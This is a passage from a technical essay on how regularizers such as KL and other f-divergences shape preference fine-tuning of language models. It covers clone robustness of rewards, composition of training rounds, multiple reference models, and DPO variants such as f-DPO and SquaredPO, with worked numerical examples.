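Even if the regularizer passes both requirements, duplicates can affect the policy through the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. No Bradley–Terry model fits these numbers exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the others in the comparison set. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%, so A gets the highest reward. If an exact copy of C is added, A still wins 60%, but B wins 63.3% because it also beats the copy 75% of the time, so B gets the highest reward. A KL-regularized policy would then increase B's probability by a larger factor than A's, although nobody's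 opinion of A or B has changed. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the copy would not affect this fit.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* formalizes the desired behavior as robustness to approximate clones. For every positive tolerance, there must be a distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than the tolerance and gives the new response a reward within the tolerance of its neighbor's. The standard method, which fits Bradley–Terry rewards with a small penalty on their squares, does not meet this requirement.

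The proposed remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. For example, if the space is a unit square and the candidates sit at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third candidate gives the two copies a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted method is robust as long as people's rewards change gradually with distance. In the example with A, B and C, A ranks first again when the two copies of C share its weight.

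These weights work in reward learning the way reference probabilities work in a KL penalty, in that a near-copy of a response takes part of an existing share instead of adding a new one. A reference model assigns a probability to every string, while the weights depend on a numerical representation of the responses and a measure of distance between them. Halpern and colleagues observe that, instead of finding duplicates, one must then specify when two responses count as close.

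A small test used a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original dataset, the standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, it gave descriptions of art the highest average reward instead. The weighted method's average rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose the setting to make the problem visible, and they caution that it is not evidence of how often near-copies distort rewards in practice.

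## What does anchoring to a reference policy determine?

The entropy bonus ignores the reference policy, and several earlier requirements needed an added condition to bring the reference into the objective correctly. One can instead start by defining what it means to stay near the reference. A minimal requirement is that training return the reference when all rewards are equal. Any penalty minimized only at the reference satisfies this, so the requirement rules out little besides the entropy bonus.

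A developer might also want fine-tuning to keep the reference policy's odds between two responses when the rewards give no reason to change them. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) study this idea for beliefs in *Inertial Updating with General Information*. In their model, a person hears a statement such as "there is an 80% chance that the treatment helps", without knowing its basis. The person then adopts the belief nearest to their prior among those that agree with the statement. They call the updating Bayesian if it preserves the prior odds among the states in which the treatment helps, and among those in which it doesn't.

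In the three-response example, the prior is the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the statement is that response 1 has probability 0.25, every f-divergence with a strictly convex, differentiable generator gives (0.25, 0.45, 0.30), which passes this test. Squared Euclidean distance gives (0.25, 0.425, 0.325), which fails it. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, their Bayesian property characterizes the f-divergences, but it doesn't determine which one is used. Two people can therefore share a prior, update in this Bayesian sense, learn that one outcome is at least twice as likely as another, and still end up with different beliefs.

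These problems have a constraint instead of a penalty. But if the divergence is convex, minimizing it subject to a required average reward gives the same policy as penalizing it with a suitable β. The statement about response 1 corresponds to a reward of 0 for that response and 1 for the others.

### Training in two steps

Suppose a developer trains a model for helpfulness with reward u, uses the result as the new reference, and then trains it for accuracy with reward v. Composition requires the final policy to match what a single round with reward u + v would produce from the original reference, with the same β throughout.

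Among f-divergences with differentiable, strictly convex generators, only KL has this property. Let x_i be the factor by which the first round changes the probability of response i, and y_i the factor for the second round. If no probability reaches zero, the first-order conditions are

u_i = β f′(x_i) + λ₁ and v_i = β f′(y_i) + λ₂.

Composition adds a third condition, u_i + v_i = β f′(x_i y_i) + λ₃. Combining the three gives

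f′(x_i y_i) = f′(x_i) + f′(y_i) + c,

with the same c for every response. We can choose the rewards to produce any factors that leave positive probabilities summing to one. So take any x and y, and give them to a response rare enough to allow both. Let a second response keep its probability in both rounds, and let a third absorb the difference. The second response has factors of 1, which makes c equal to −f′(1). Therefore

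f′(xy) − f′(1) = [f′(x) − f′(1)] + [f′(y) − f′(1)].

This equation earlier showed that KL is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, so f must generate a multiple of KL. The inverse of f′ is then an exponential, so each round multiplies the reference by an exponential in the reward, and the exponents add over two rounds.

The table shows the probability of response 1 when both rounds use the rewards (0, 1, 1) and β = 1.

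| Regularizer | After one round | After two rounds | One round with the rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 26.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Forward KL | 29.3% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Chi-squared | 25% | 6.25% | 0% |

Even when every response keeps a positive probability, chi-squared can give different results for two rounds of training and one combined round. At β = 2, response 1 ends with 25.8% after two rounds and 25% after one combined round. The order of training also matters. With β = 1 and one of the rewards changed to (0, 0, 1), response 1 ends with 17.5% when that reward comes second, 16% when it comes first, and 15% when the developer adds the rewards. With KL, it ends with 17.9% in all three cases.

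Outside the f-divergences, many divergences besides KL satisfy composition. For a Bregman divergence, the first-order condition equates the reward with β times the change in the slopes of F, plus a constant. These changes add up over two rounds, so every Bregman divergence satisfies composition as long as no probability reaches zero. For example, F = −Σ log π_i always satisfies it because it keeps every probability positive. Bregman divergences generally don't preserve the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses, while f-divergences preserve these odds but generally fail composition. KL is the only divergence in both families.

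Independence of irrelevant alternatives led to policies proportional to w_i exp(b r_i) but left the weights w_i free. Composition can also determine these weights if they may depend on the reference. It requires the weights computed from the first round's policy to be proportional to that policy. Any policy without zeros can result from a first round, so the weights must always equal the reference probabilities, and the regularizer must be KL. Soft Preference Learning, which raises the reference probabilities to a power, does not satisfy composition because the second round applies the power again.

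### The reference as a prior

Fan describes the KL-regularized optimum as a generalized Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r_i/β) replaces the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if hypothesis i is true. In some cases the match is exact. Suppose a reviewer approves responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each response's reward is β times the logarithm of its approval probability. The optimal policy is then (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), the distribution of the reference model's approved responses. A second, independent review would multiply the probabilities again, and the order of the reviews would not matter.

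Ordinary rewards don't correspond to the probability of any event, so the likelihood is usually just an analogy. The coefficient β determines how much weight the evidence gets.

Bissiri and Walker proved the composition result in this setting in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2012). They studied how to update beliefs on information that has no likelihood, such as an expert's remark that some quantity is close to zero. They represent the remark by a loss, such as a constant times the square of the quantity. The new belief minimizes the expected loss plus an f-divergence from the old belief. If we read losses as negative rewards, this is the fine-tuning objective with β = 1.

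The coherence condition requires that updating on all the information at once give the same belief as updating in steps. If this must hold for every prior, every loss and every sequence of information, the divergence must be a positive multiple of KL. The theorem assumes that the generator is convex, but not that it is differentiable.

The first step of the proof rules out generators with a finite slope at zero. With such a generator, strong enough information would reduce an outcome's probability to exactly zero, where it would stay, while equally strong contrary information would raise it to one. The result would then depend on which came first, which violates the condition that order doesn't matter. The rest of the proof derives the equation above from just two outcomes. Earlier theorems about two outcomes had exceptions, but this proof avoids them because the prior can vary. When the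 first outcome's prior probability is tiny, the factor for the other outcome is close to 1, so the other outcome can serve as the response that never changed.

Coherence is a compelling condition for beliefs because earlier evidence still counts when new evidence arrives. Whether it is desirable in training depends on the developer's purpose. If a second reward is meant to correct the first, adding the two would preserve the mistake.

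### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In 1980, Shore and Johnson asked how one should revise a prior after learning certain averages, such as the mean of a measured quantity. Their axioms concern the answers that a rule gives, not the formula it minimizes. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list the axioms for a uniform prior, where minimizing KL means maximizing Shannon entropy:

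- Uniqueness: the rule gives a single answer.
- Permutation invariance: renumbering the states only renumbers the answer.
- Subset independence: if separate groups of states come with separate information, one can update each group by itself or all the states together.
- System independence: if separate systems come with separate information, one can update each system by itself or all of them jointly.
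- Maximality: without any information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon entropy qualifies, or KL divergence when the prior is not uniform. Increasing functions of these also qualify, since they have the same optimum under any constraints. According to Jizba and Korbel, the first three axioms allow any measure that is a sum of one term per state, or an increasing function of such a sum. The choice among these measures depends on the system independence axiom, and people have disagreed about what it requires.

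Shore and Johnson's proof uses a strong version, which requires the two systems to be independent in the joint solution. In fine-tuning, suppose one prompt asks two unrelated questions, and the reference answers them independently. Each question has three possible answers, with the reference probabilities and rewards of the running example, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the two answers. Let x_i be the factor for answer i when the model is trained on the first question alone, and y_j the factor for answer j when it is trained on the second alone. The strong version requires the factor for the pair to be x_i y_j. The first-order conditions then give the same equation as composition, so KL is again the only f-divergence that meets the requirement.

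Other divergences create correlations between the two answers. With chi-squared and β = 1, the factor for each pair equals its total reward, which is 0, 1 or 2. The model gives the first of the three answers to each question a quarter of the time, but never to both questions together. Under KL, it gives that answer to both questions 7.2% of the time, as independence implies. Under forward KL, it gives that answer to each question 27.4% of the time and to both 10.2% of the time, more than the 7.5% that independence would imply. Forward KL is additive, so an additive penalty does not guarantee that the optimal choices are independent.

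### The objection to strong independence

Jos Uffink argued that the axioms, as Shore and Johnson stated them, permit much more than Shannon entropy. In the version that Jizba and Korbel give, the permitted measures are all the increasing functions of

(Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), for any q > 0.

For each q, Rényi and Tsallis entropy both belong to this class and give the same answers. Setting q = 1 gives Shannon entropy. Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to the step in which Shore and Johnson infer independent systems from independent information. They point out that having no information about an interaction is not the same as knowing that there is none. Adding strong system independence as a separate axiom restores the uniqueness of Shannon entropy.

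How large the class is depends on how one reads the weaker axiom. Korbel states it as a condition on marginals, the separate distributions of the two systems: those of the joint answer must equal the answers for each system alone. Taken literally, this allows only q = 1 and q = 2, provided that no probability reaches zero. For other values of q, the joint answer has probabilities of the form

(a + b I_i + c J_j)^(1/(q−1)),

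where I and J are the measured quantities. Summing over the states of the second system must give a power of the same kind in I_i alone. In general, that works only if the exponent is 1, which means q = 2, or in the exponential limit q = 1.

A case with q = 3 shows the failure. The first system has three states with values 0, 1 and 2 and a mean of 1.153, and the second has two states with probabilities of 21.2% and 78.8%. Solving for both systems jointly gives the first system's states probabilities of 24.8%, 35.1% and 40.1%, while solving for the first system alone gives 25.4%, 33.9% and 40.7%.

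The whole class does pass a different test, in which the systems are known in advance to be independent and only joint distributions of the form s_i t_j are compared. The sum Σ (s_i t_j)^q then factors into Σ s_i^q times Σ t_j^q, so optimizing each factor separately gives the joint answer for every q. On this reading, independence is assumed from the start, so it can't determine which entropy to use.

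Korbel's 2026 review describes the debate that followed among physicists. Steve Pressé and collaborators held that entropies other than Shannon's can introduce biases that the data don't support, and they read system independence in the strong sense. Tsallis questioned whether that reading suits strongly correlated systems, and Pressé's group defended it. Jizba and Korbel sided with Uffink in 2018, using examples from physics. In one example, the data are the average of a measurement on a pair of quantum particles. For averages between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximizing Shannon entropy predicts that the particles are entangled, a purely quantum form of correlation, even though a state without entanglement fits the data equally well. Setting q to 2 or more avoids that prediction.

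Jizba and Korbel then returned to Shannon's axioms in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019). They replaced ordinary addition in the chain rule with a more general operation and arrived at the same class of entropies.

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) argue in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* that strong independence makes the number of typical configurations multiply when two systems combine, so the number grows exponentially with size. They recommend an entropy with a different q where correlations make the number grow faster or slower. Korbel concludes that strong independence is appropriate when we know that the systems are independent, but not when we only have separate information about each.

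The case for the strong version is better in fine-tuning than in physics. A physicist's uniform prior often stands for ignorance, so a lack of evidence for correlations is little reason to think they are absent. A developer has the reference policy, including any correlations between its answers. If the reference answers two questions independently and the reward scores the answers separately, neither is a reason for the trained model never to give the first answer to both. A developer who wants to stay near the reference has good reason to exclude such correlations. However, the axiom matters only for parts of a single response, because the usual objective already treats prompts separately.

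### Matching averages

*On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) proves another uniqueness theorem for KL. If an ideal policy cannot be observed in full but its average score on some measure is known, one could choose the policy nearest to the reference that has the same average. For example, if the measure scores the three responses 0, 1 and 2, and the ideal policy averages 1.4, the nearest policy under KL is (0.159, 0.283, 0.559). As the required average varies, the chosen policies form a family. In this example, with KL, the family consists of the policies that KL-regularized training can reach with rewards proportional to the score.

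One could also look for the member of this family nearest to the ideal policy. That seems to require knowing the ideal policy, but for KL the answer is again the member with the right average. The reason is an identity that resembles Pythagoras' theorem:

KL(ideal‖member) = KL(ideal‖match) + KL(match‖member),

where "match" is the member with the right average. Only the last term depends on which member one picks, and it is smallest at the match.

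Chi-squared has its own family, whose member with an average of 1.4 is (0.098, 0.403, 0.498). But if the ideal policy is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the nearest member by chi-squared has an average of about 1.28. Bec and colleagues give similar counterexamples for forward KL and for the Hellinger divergence, whose generator is (√t − 1)²/2. They prove that among f-divergences whose generator f has a continuous second derivative, only multiples of KL make the two answers agree for all references and targets, whichever measures one uses. The proof shows that f(t) − t f′(t) must have a constant slope. This slope is −t f″(t), so f″ is proportional to 1/t, and integrating twice gives KL.

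Every Bregman divergence also has the projection property, so the property again singles out KL only among the f-divergences. Bec and colleagues focus mainly on distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. They estimate it from a few averages, and the projection property helps to bound the error. Developers who fine-tune on preferences usually have a reward rather than the averages of an ideal policy, so the property gives them a weaker reason to choose KL.

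### Which direction of KL?

Requiring either composition or strong independence selects reverse KL. A developer who requires neither still has to choose between forward and reverse KL, because both meet the weaker requirements.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimal policy under forward KL, which in the notation used here is

π_i = β ref_i / (λ − r_i).

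Under forward KL, a response's probability is inversely proportional to λ − r_i, where r_i is its reward and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As the reward falls, the probability shrinks much more slowly than under reverse KL, where the decline is exponential. For example, if two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.1, the worse response has a probability of 4.8% under forward KL and 0.0045% under reverse KL.

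In fine-tuning, the direction of the KL penalty changes the target distribution, but neither direction changes the relative odds of answers that earn the same reward. If one correct answer has a reference probability of 9% and another has 1%, and both earn the same reward, the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. Forward KL gives worse answers more probability than reverse KL does, but it doesn't raise the rarer correct answer relative to the more common one. The common rule of thumb that reverse KL concentrates on one good answer while forward KL covers them all applies when a model with limited flexibility has to imitate a fixed target distribution.

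The rule of thumb matters when a network can't represent the optimal policy exactly. Maximizing the objective with a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π_opt), by the identity used to prove π_opt optimal. Fan shows that another common method minimizes KL(π_opt‖π). It samples responses from the reference, weights each by exp(r_i/β), and trains the network to imitate them. Both methods have the same target, so "forward KL" can refer either to the penalty that defines the target or to how training approaches it, and only the penalty's direction affects the optimal policy.

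Comparative information, such as "A is at least twice as likely as B", can favor forward KL. Dominiak and colleagues show that an independence condition on such statements singles out a divergence they call KL, which is forward KL in our terminology. Suppose we start from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and learn that response 3 is at least as likely as response 2. Forward KL gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which leaves response 1 unchanged. Reverse KL gives about (0.505, 0.247, 0.247), which slightly raises the probability of response 1 even though the information was only about responses 2 and 3. So reverse KL is the natural choice for rewards that add up, but not for every kind of information.

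### Which reference?

None of these requirements says which model should be the reference, or what to do with several. A developer might have one model that is good at code and another that is good at conversation, and penalize departures from both. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the exact optimum for a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties. If the weights α_k sum to one, then

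Σ α_k KL(π‖ref_k) = KL(π‖G) + a constant,

where G is proportional to the product of the reference probabilities, each raised to the power α_k. This weighted geometric mean appears because KL is linear in the logarithm of the reference. The problem therefore reduces to ordinary KL regularization with G as the reference. Soft Preference Learning is a special case when its entropy coefficient is the larger of the two, with the uniform distribution as a second reference.

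Forward KL is linear in the reference itself, so a weighted sum of forward KL penalties has the same optimum as a single penalty whose reference is the ordinary weighted average of the references. The table shows the difference for two references with equal weights when all rewards are equal. The last row uses an approximation for reverse KL that Le and colleagues proposed in 2024, before the exact solution was known.

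| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Reference B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Reverse KL to both (geometric mean) | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.322 |
| Forward KL to both (average) | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.090 |
| Approximation (harmonic mean) | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.695 |

The geometric mean favors responses that are reasonably likely under every reference, even if they aren't the most likely under any. It gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under at least one reference, while the average does so only when all of them give it zero. The average may be closer to what the developer wants if the references are specialists in different subjects. The geometric mean suppresses harmful responses more strongly when each reference makes a different kind of them unlikely.

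One way to choose between the two is to require a version of composition. A developer could fine-tune each reference with a KL penalty and then combine the results, or combine the references first and fine-tune once. The order makes no difference with the geometric mean, because fine-tuning multiplies every reference by the same exponential, but it does with the average. If response 1 has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and β = 1, averaging after fine-tuning gives response 1 a probability of 49%, while averaging before gives it 69%.

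A developer who uses a single reference must also choose which point in training to take it from. If the developer never updates the reference, each round's optimum depends on that round's reward and not on earlier ones. If the developer replaces it with the latest policy after every round, the updates compose, so n rounds on the same reward are equivalent to one round with coefficient β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 would allow the model to move as far from the original reference as one round at β = 0.1, even though each round penalizes departures from its own reference at β = 1.

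A mixture of the two penalties avoids this. Suppose a share w of the KL penalty is measured against the original model and the rest against the latest policy. In each round, the log-ratio of the new policy to the original is then (1 − w) times the previous log-ratio plus r_i/β, up to a constant shared by all responses. If the reward stays the same, these log-ratios approach r_i/(wβ), so the policy settles where a single round with coefficient wβ would put it. With w = 1/2 and β = 1, response 1 in the running example levels off at 11.9% instead of falling toward zero.

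## Which regularizers allow direct training on preference pairs?

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, much like training a classifier. It needs no separate reward model and, unlike reinforcement learning, no new responses during training. The method relies on an algebraic cancellation that only some regularizers produce.

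### How the normalizer cancels

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is ref_i exp(r_i/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

r_i = β log(π_i/ref_i) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l,

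r_w − r_l = β log(π_w/ref_w) − β log(π_l/ref_l).

We call the right side the margin, m. A rater prefers w with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and DPO maximizes the probability of the observed choices by minimizing the average of log(1 + exp(−m)). Each margin depends on four probabilities, which the two models compute directly.

For example, with reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 3, 3) and β = 1, the KL policy is (0.047, 0.572, 0.381). It multiplies the reference probability of response 2 by 1.905 and that of response 1 by 0.095. The ratio of these factors is about e³, so the margin equals the reward gap of 3. The margins also determine the policy if comparisons link all the responses. DPO therefore has the same target as RLHF if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and the policy can be any distribution.

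Yang and colleagues add the condition that the RLHF-optimal policy must itself favor the response people prefer, but the algebra does not use it. In the earlier case where RLHF gives the preferred response a probability of only 20.6%, DPO's loss is lowest at the same 20.6%. A developer may well object to this policy, but the objection applies to the KL penalty, which both methods share. Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that pushes the policy to favor the preferred response, which changes the objective.

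### Replacing KL with another f-divergence

Wang and colleagues extended DPO to other f-divergences. In the first-order condition, r_i = β f′(π_i/ref_i) + λ, the multiplier λ is the same for every response, so it cancels as β log Z did:

r_w − r_l = β f′(π_w/ref_w) − β f′(π_l/ref_l).

Putting this margin into the same loss gives a method called f-DPO. Under forward KL, for instance, the margin is β(ref_l/π_l − ref_w/π_w). *A Dual Optimization View to Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2025) points out that many f-divergences have no known formula for the normalization, so the cancellation is even more useful for them than for KL.

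The first-order condition holds as an equation only for responses with positive probability under the optimal policy. With the same reference and rewards and a chi-squared penalty, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the optimal policy is (0, 0.6, 0.4). It gives response 1 zero probability and doubles the reference probabilities of responses 2 and 3. The formula therefore gives a margin between responses 2 and 1 of f′(2) − f′(0) = 1 − (−1) = 2, although the reward gap is 3. Raters prefer response 2 to response 1 about 95% of the time, but the formula gives 88%.

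No correction to the formula could fix this, because the policy would be the same whether the reward of response 1 were 1, 0 or −30. Direct training also has a different target here. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the chi-squared version of the loss is lowest at about (0, 0.594, 0.406). Two-stage RLHF does not have this difficulty, and Latham and Moharrami give the optimal policy for any strictly convex generator, including cases where some probabilities are zero.

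### The exact condition

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) determined in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* when a generator f allows the substitution for all rewards, references and values of β. Suppose f is continuous, has a continuous derivative for t > 0, and f′(t) has a limit, possibly infinite, as t approaches 0. Then the substitution works if and only if that limit is minus infinity.

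Suppose a policy gives response i no probability, and move a small amount ε to it from response j. The score changes by approximately

ε [r_i − r_j + β f′(π_j/ref_j) − β s],

where s is the average slope of f between 0 and ε/ref_i. If the slope falls to minus infinity, the bracket is positive for small enough ε, however bad response i is, so the original policy was not optimal. Every response then has positive probability at the optimum, and the first-order condition holds for every pair. If the slope is bounded below, a large enough lead for another response makes it optimal to drop response i, and the chi-squared problem appears.

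When f′ has no limit at zero, the condition is that the average slope (f(t) − f(0))/t takes arbitrarily negative values arbitrarily close to zero. An infinite f(0) is also sufficient. The four divergences in the first section's table that meet the condition are the ones whose optimal policy never drops a response.

This argument does not require f to be convex, although Wang and colleagues assumed it was. Pipano and colleagues therefore propose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is convex only up to t = e, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. Its penalty is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the reference.

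Because this generator is not convex, different policies can imply the same reward gaps. Its slope is (log t)/t, which rises until t = e and then falls, and it has the same value at t = 2 and t = 4. Suppose the reference is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The policies (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) then imply the same reward gap for every pair, so no amount of preference data can separate them under the SquaredPO loss. Both are also optimal for β = 1 and rewards (1.733, 1.733, 0). Each scores 0.7274, while an even split between the first two responses scores 0.7268. Both optimal policies thus give different probabilities to two responses with the same reward and the same reference probability, and which response gets more is arbitrary.

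The condition of Pipano and colleagues guarantees that every optimal policy satisfies the margin formula, but when f is nonconvex, a policy can satisfy the formula without being optimal. A penalty with a nonconvex f also violates the data processing inequality, which requires f to be convex.

### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this likelihood displacement and cites work that links it to preference pairs whose two responses are similar. The usual measure of success doesn't detect it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines accuracy by whether the chosen response's probability rose relative to the rejected one's, which can happen even when both fall. The lost probability goes to other outputs, and *Gradient-Gated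 DPO* (2026) describes it concentrating on those the model was already confident in.

This is possible because the loss depends only on responses in the dataset. In the earlier example, the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If raters compare only responses 1 and 2, and prefer response 2 by a reward gap of 1, then DPO's loss with β = 1 is lowest whenever π_2/π_1 = 0.6e ≈ 1.63. The policy (0.269, 0.439, 0.292) meets this condition, but so does (0.038, 0.062, 0.9), where the preferred response's probability has fallen by about four fifths from 0.3. In RLHF, the reward model would also score response 3, and the penalty would apply to it.

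Pipano and colleagues prove that, for any generator that meets their condition, an objective that penalizes departures from the reference only for responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same f-DPO loss as the full penalty. Now suppose that f has its unique minimum at t = c, where c is at most 1, and that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it. They show that any optimal policy for this objective then gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. If one had more, moving the excess to the response outside the dataset would reduce the penalty without reducing the expected reward.

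For KL, f(t) = t log t has its minimum at t = 1/e, so both winners and losers would fall to 37% of their reference probabilities or less. Pipano and colleagues conclude that f should have its minimum at t = 1 or above, and they call such generators displacement-resistant. SquaredPO's generator has its minimum at t = 1.

This second condition depends on how one writes the generator, which weakens it. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the divergence or the f-DPO loss. For example, t log t − t + 1 also generates KL and has its minimum at 1, so DPO would count as displacement-resistant too. Conversely, (log t)²/2 + t − 1 gives the SquaredPO loss but has its minimum at 0.567, so SquaredPO would not.

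No choice of f can rule out displacement at the minimum of the loss. In the example, response 3 can be held at any probability below 1. As the remaining probability shifts between responses 1 and 2, the margin runs from minus infinity to infinity for every f that allows direct training, so some split makes it equal 1. For SquaredPO, the policy (0.0615, 0.0385, 0.9) minimizes the loss and gives both compared responses about an eighth of their reference probabilities. Pipano and colleagues say that their condition is necessary but has not been shown to be sufficient, and that their theory covers optimal solutions, not the path that training takes.

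Another remedy keeps f unchanged and adds a term to the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) penalizes changes in the total probability of the responses seen for a prompt, after adjusting for length. In the example, this penalty would favor policies that keep response 3 near its original probability of 20%.

### What SquaredPO does in practice

SquaredPO's margin looks like DPO's, except that each response has its own coefficient, β ref/π, which grows as the response loses probability. Pipano and colleagues argue that this growth counteracts displacement during training.

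The effect is very large at the small β they used, 0.01. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability, DPO must reduce the rejected response's probability by a factor of e^294 to predict a 95% preference. SquaredPO only has to reduce it to 1.4% of its reference value, so the loss gives much less incentive to move the policy far.

Pipano and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts that each come with a preferred and a rejected summary. They trained for up to four passes over the data, updating only a small set of added weights. They then used GPT-4 to compare summaries of 512 held-out posts from before and after fine-tuning.

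| Epochs | DPO's win rate against the original model | SquaredPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO did not decline with longer training as DPO did, but it never did much better than the original model. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Among those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B and another dataset, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. The two methods were nearly equal on general benchmarks after one epoch. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures the length-corrected win rate against a strong model, DPO scored 29.6% and SquaredPO scored 29.2%.

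All the methods used the same β, a standard choice for DPO. At that value SquaredPO penalizes large decreases much more heavily, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. DPO with a larger β might also have performed better.

### Deriving the penalty from proper losses

*Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different requirement. The policy produced by the first stage of training should be the best possible reference for a second stage, whatever the rewards. Formally, the penalty for any given policy must be smallest when the reference equals that policy. A loss with this property is called proper, a term from forecasting theory, where a proper loss makes it optimal to report one's true beliefs.

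This alone excludes very little, because every f-divergence with a convex generator is smallest when the two distributions agree. The important assumption is about the penalty's form. The paper relies on Leonard Savage's theory, which covers losses that average, over actual outcomes, a term that depends only on the forecast. In fine-tuning, the penalty would average, over the policy's responses, a term computed from the reference. Cross-entropy, shown earlier to be a poor regularizer, has this form and is proper. The revised version of the paper, *DPO Unchained* (2025), also requires the penalty's lowest value to be zero, which means subtracting its value when the two distributions agree. The result is a Bregman divergence.

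For a Bregman penalty built from a convex function F, the reward is r_i = β ∂_iF(π) − β ∂_iF(π_ref) + λ if no probability is zero. The multiplier λ cancels again, but ∂_iF can depend on the probabilities of all responses, so training would require a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues prove that if there are at least three responses and each term of the proper loss depends only on its own response's probability, the loss must be logarithmic and the penalty must be KL.

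The conclusion is too strong if one only wants cheap training. Any term shared by all responses cancels from the difference between two rewards, so the individual terms may contain one. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) cites a result of Dawid's about losses of this wider kind: the proper ones are those generated by F = Σ φ(π_i), for a convex function φ. The margin is then

β [φ′(π_w) − φ′(ref_w) − φ′(π_l) + φ′(ref_l)],

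which again needs only four probabilities. With φ = −log, for example, each response contributes β(1/ref − 1/π). Zhou and colleagues offer a similar way out, which adds up a two-way loss for each response against all the rest. A method called ORPO uses it with logarithms, so that log odds take the place of log probabilities.

Their framework doesn't cover f-DPO, as they acknowledge. The two approaches extend DPO in different directions, and KL is the only divergence they share.

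### Changing the loss but not the regularizer

So far the regularizer has determined how to compute the margin from the policy. A developer must also choose a loss that compares margins with the data, and that choice is largely separate. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, keep DPO's margin and replace its loss. Let R = exp(−m), the model's odds against the chosen response. If a share p of raters prefers that response, the true odds against it are (1 − p)/p, so training amounts to estimating a ratio. For any strictly convex, smooth function h, they use the loss

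h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

Raters who prefer the other response contribute the same expression with R and 1/R exchanged. Averaging over both groups and differentiating in R gives

[pR − (1 − p)] × [h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R³].

The second bracket is positive, so the only minimum is at R = (1 − p)/p, whatever h is. One choice of h gives DPO, and others give losses based on two older ratio estimation methods, KLIEP and LSIF. All have the same optimal policy as DPO if the policy can be any distribution. *BSO* (2026) uses this work to build a safety training method.

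Other losses can change the target even though the regularizer still enters through KL's log-ratios. For identity preference optimization (IPO), the table uses the loss given in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), up to scale.

| Loss for one pair | Best margin if a share p prefers w | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−m)) (DPO) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | Infinite |
| e^(−m) − m (KLIEP) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | Infinite |
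| e^(−2m) − 2e^m (LSIF) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | Infinite |
| e^(−m) (exponential) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.42 | Infinite |
| (m − 1)² (IPO) | 2p − 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

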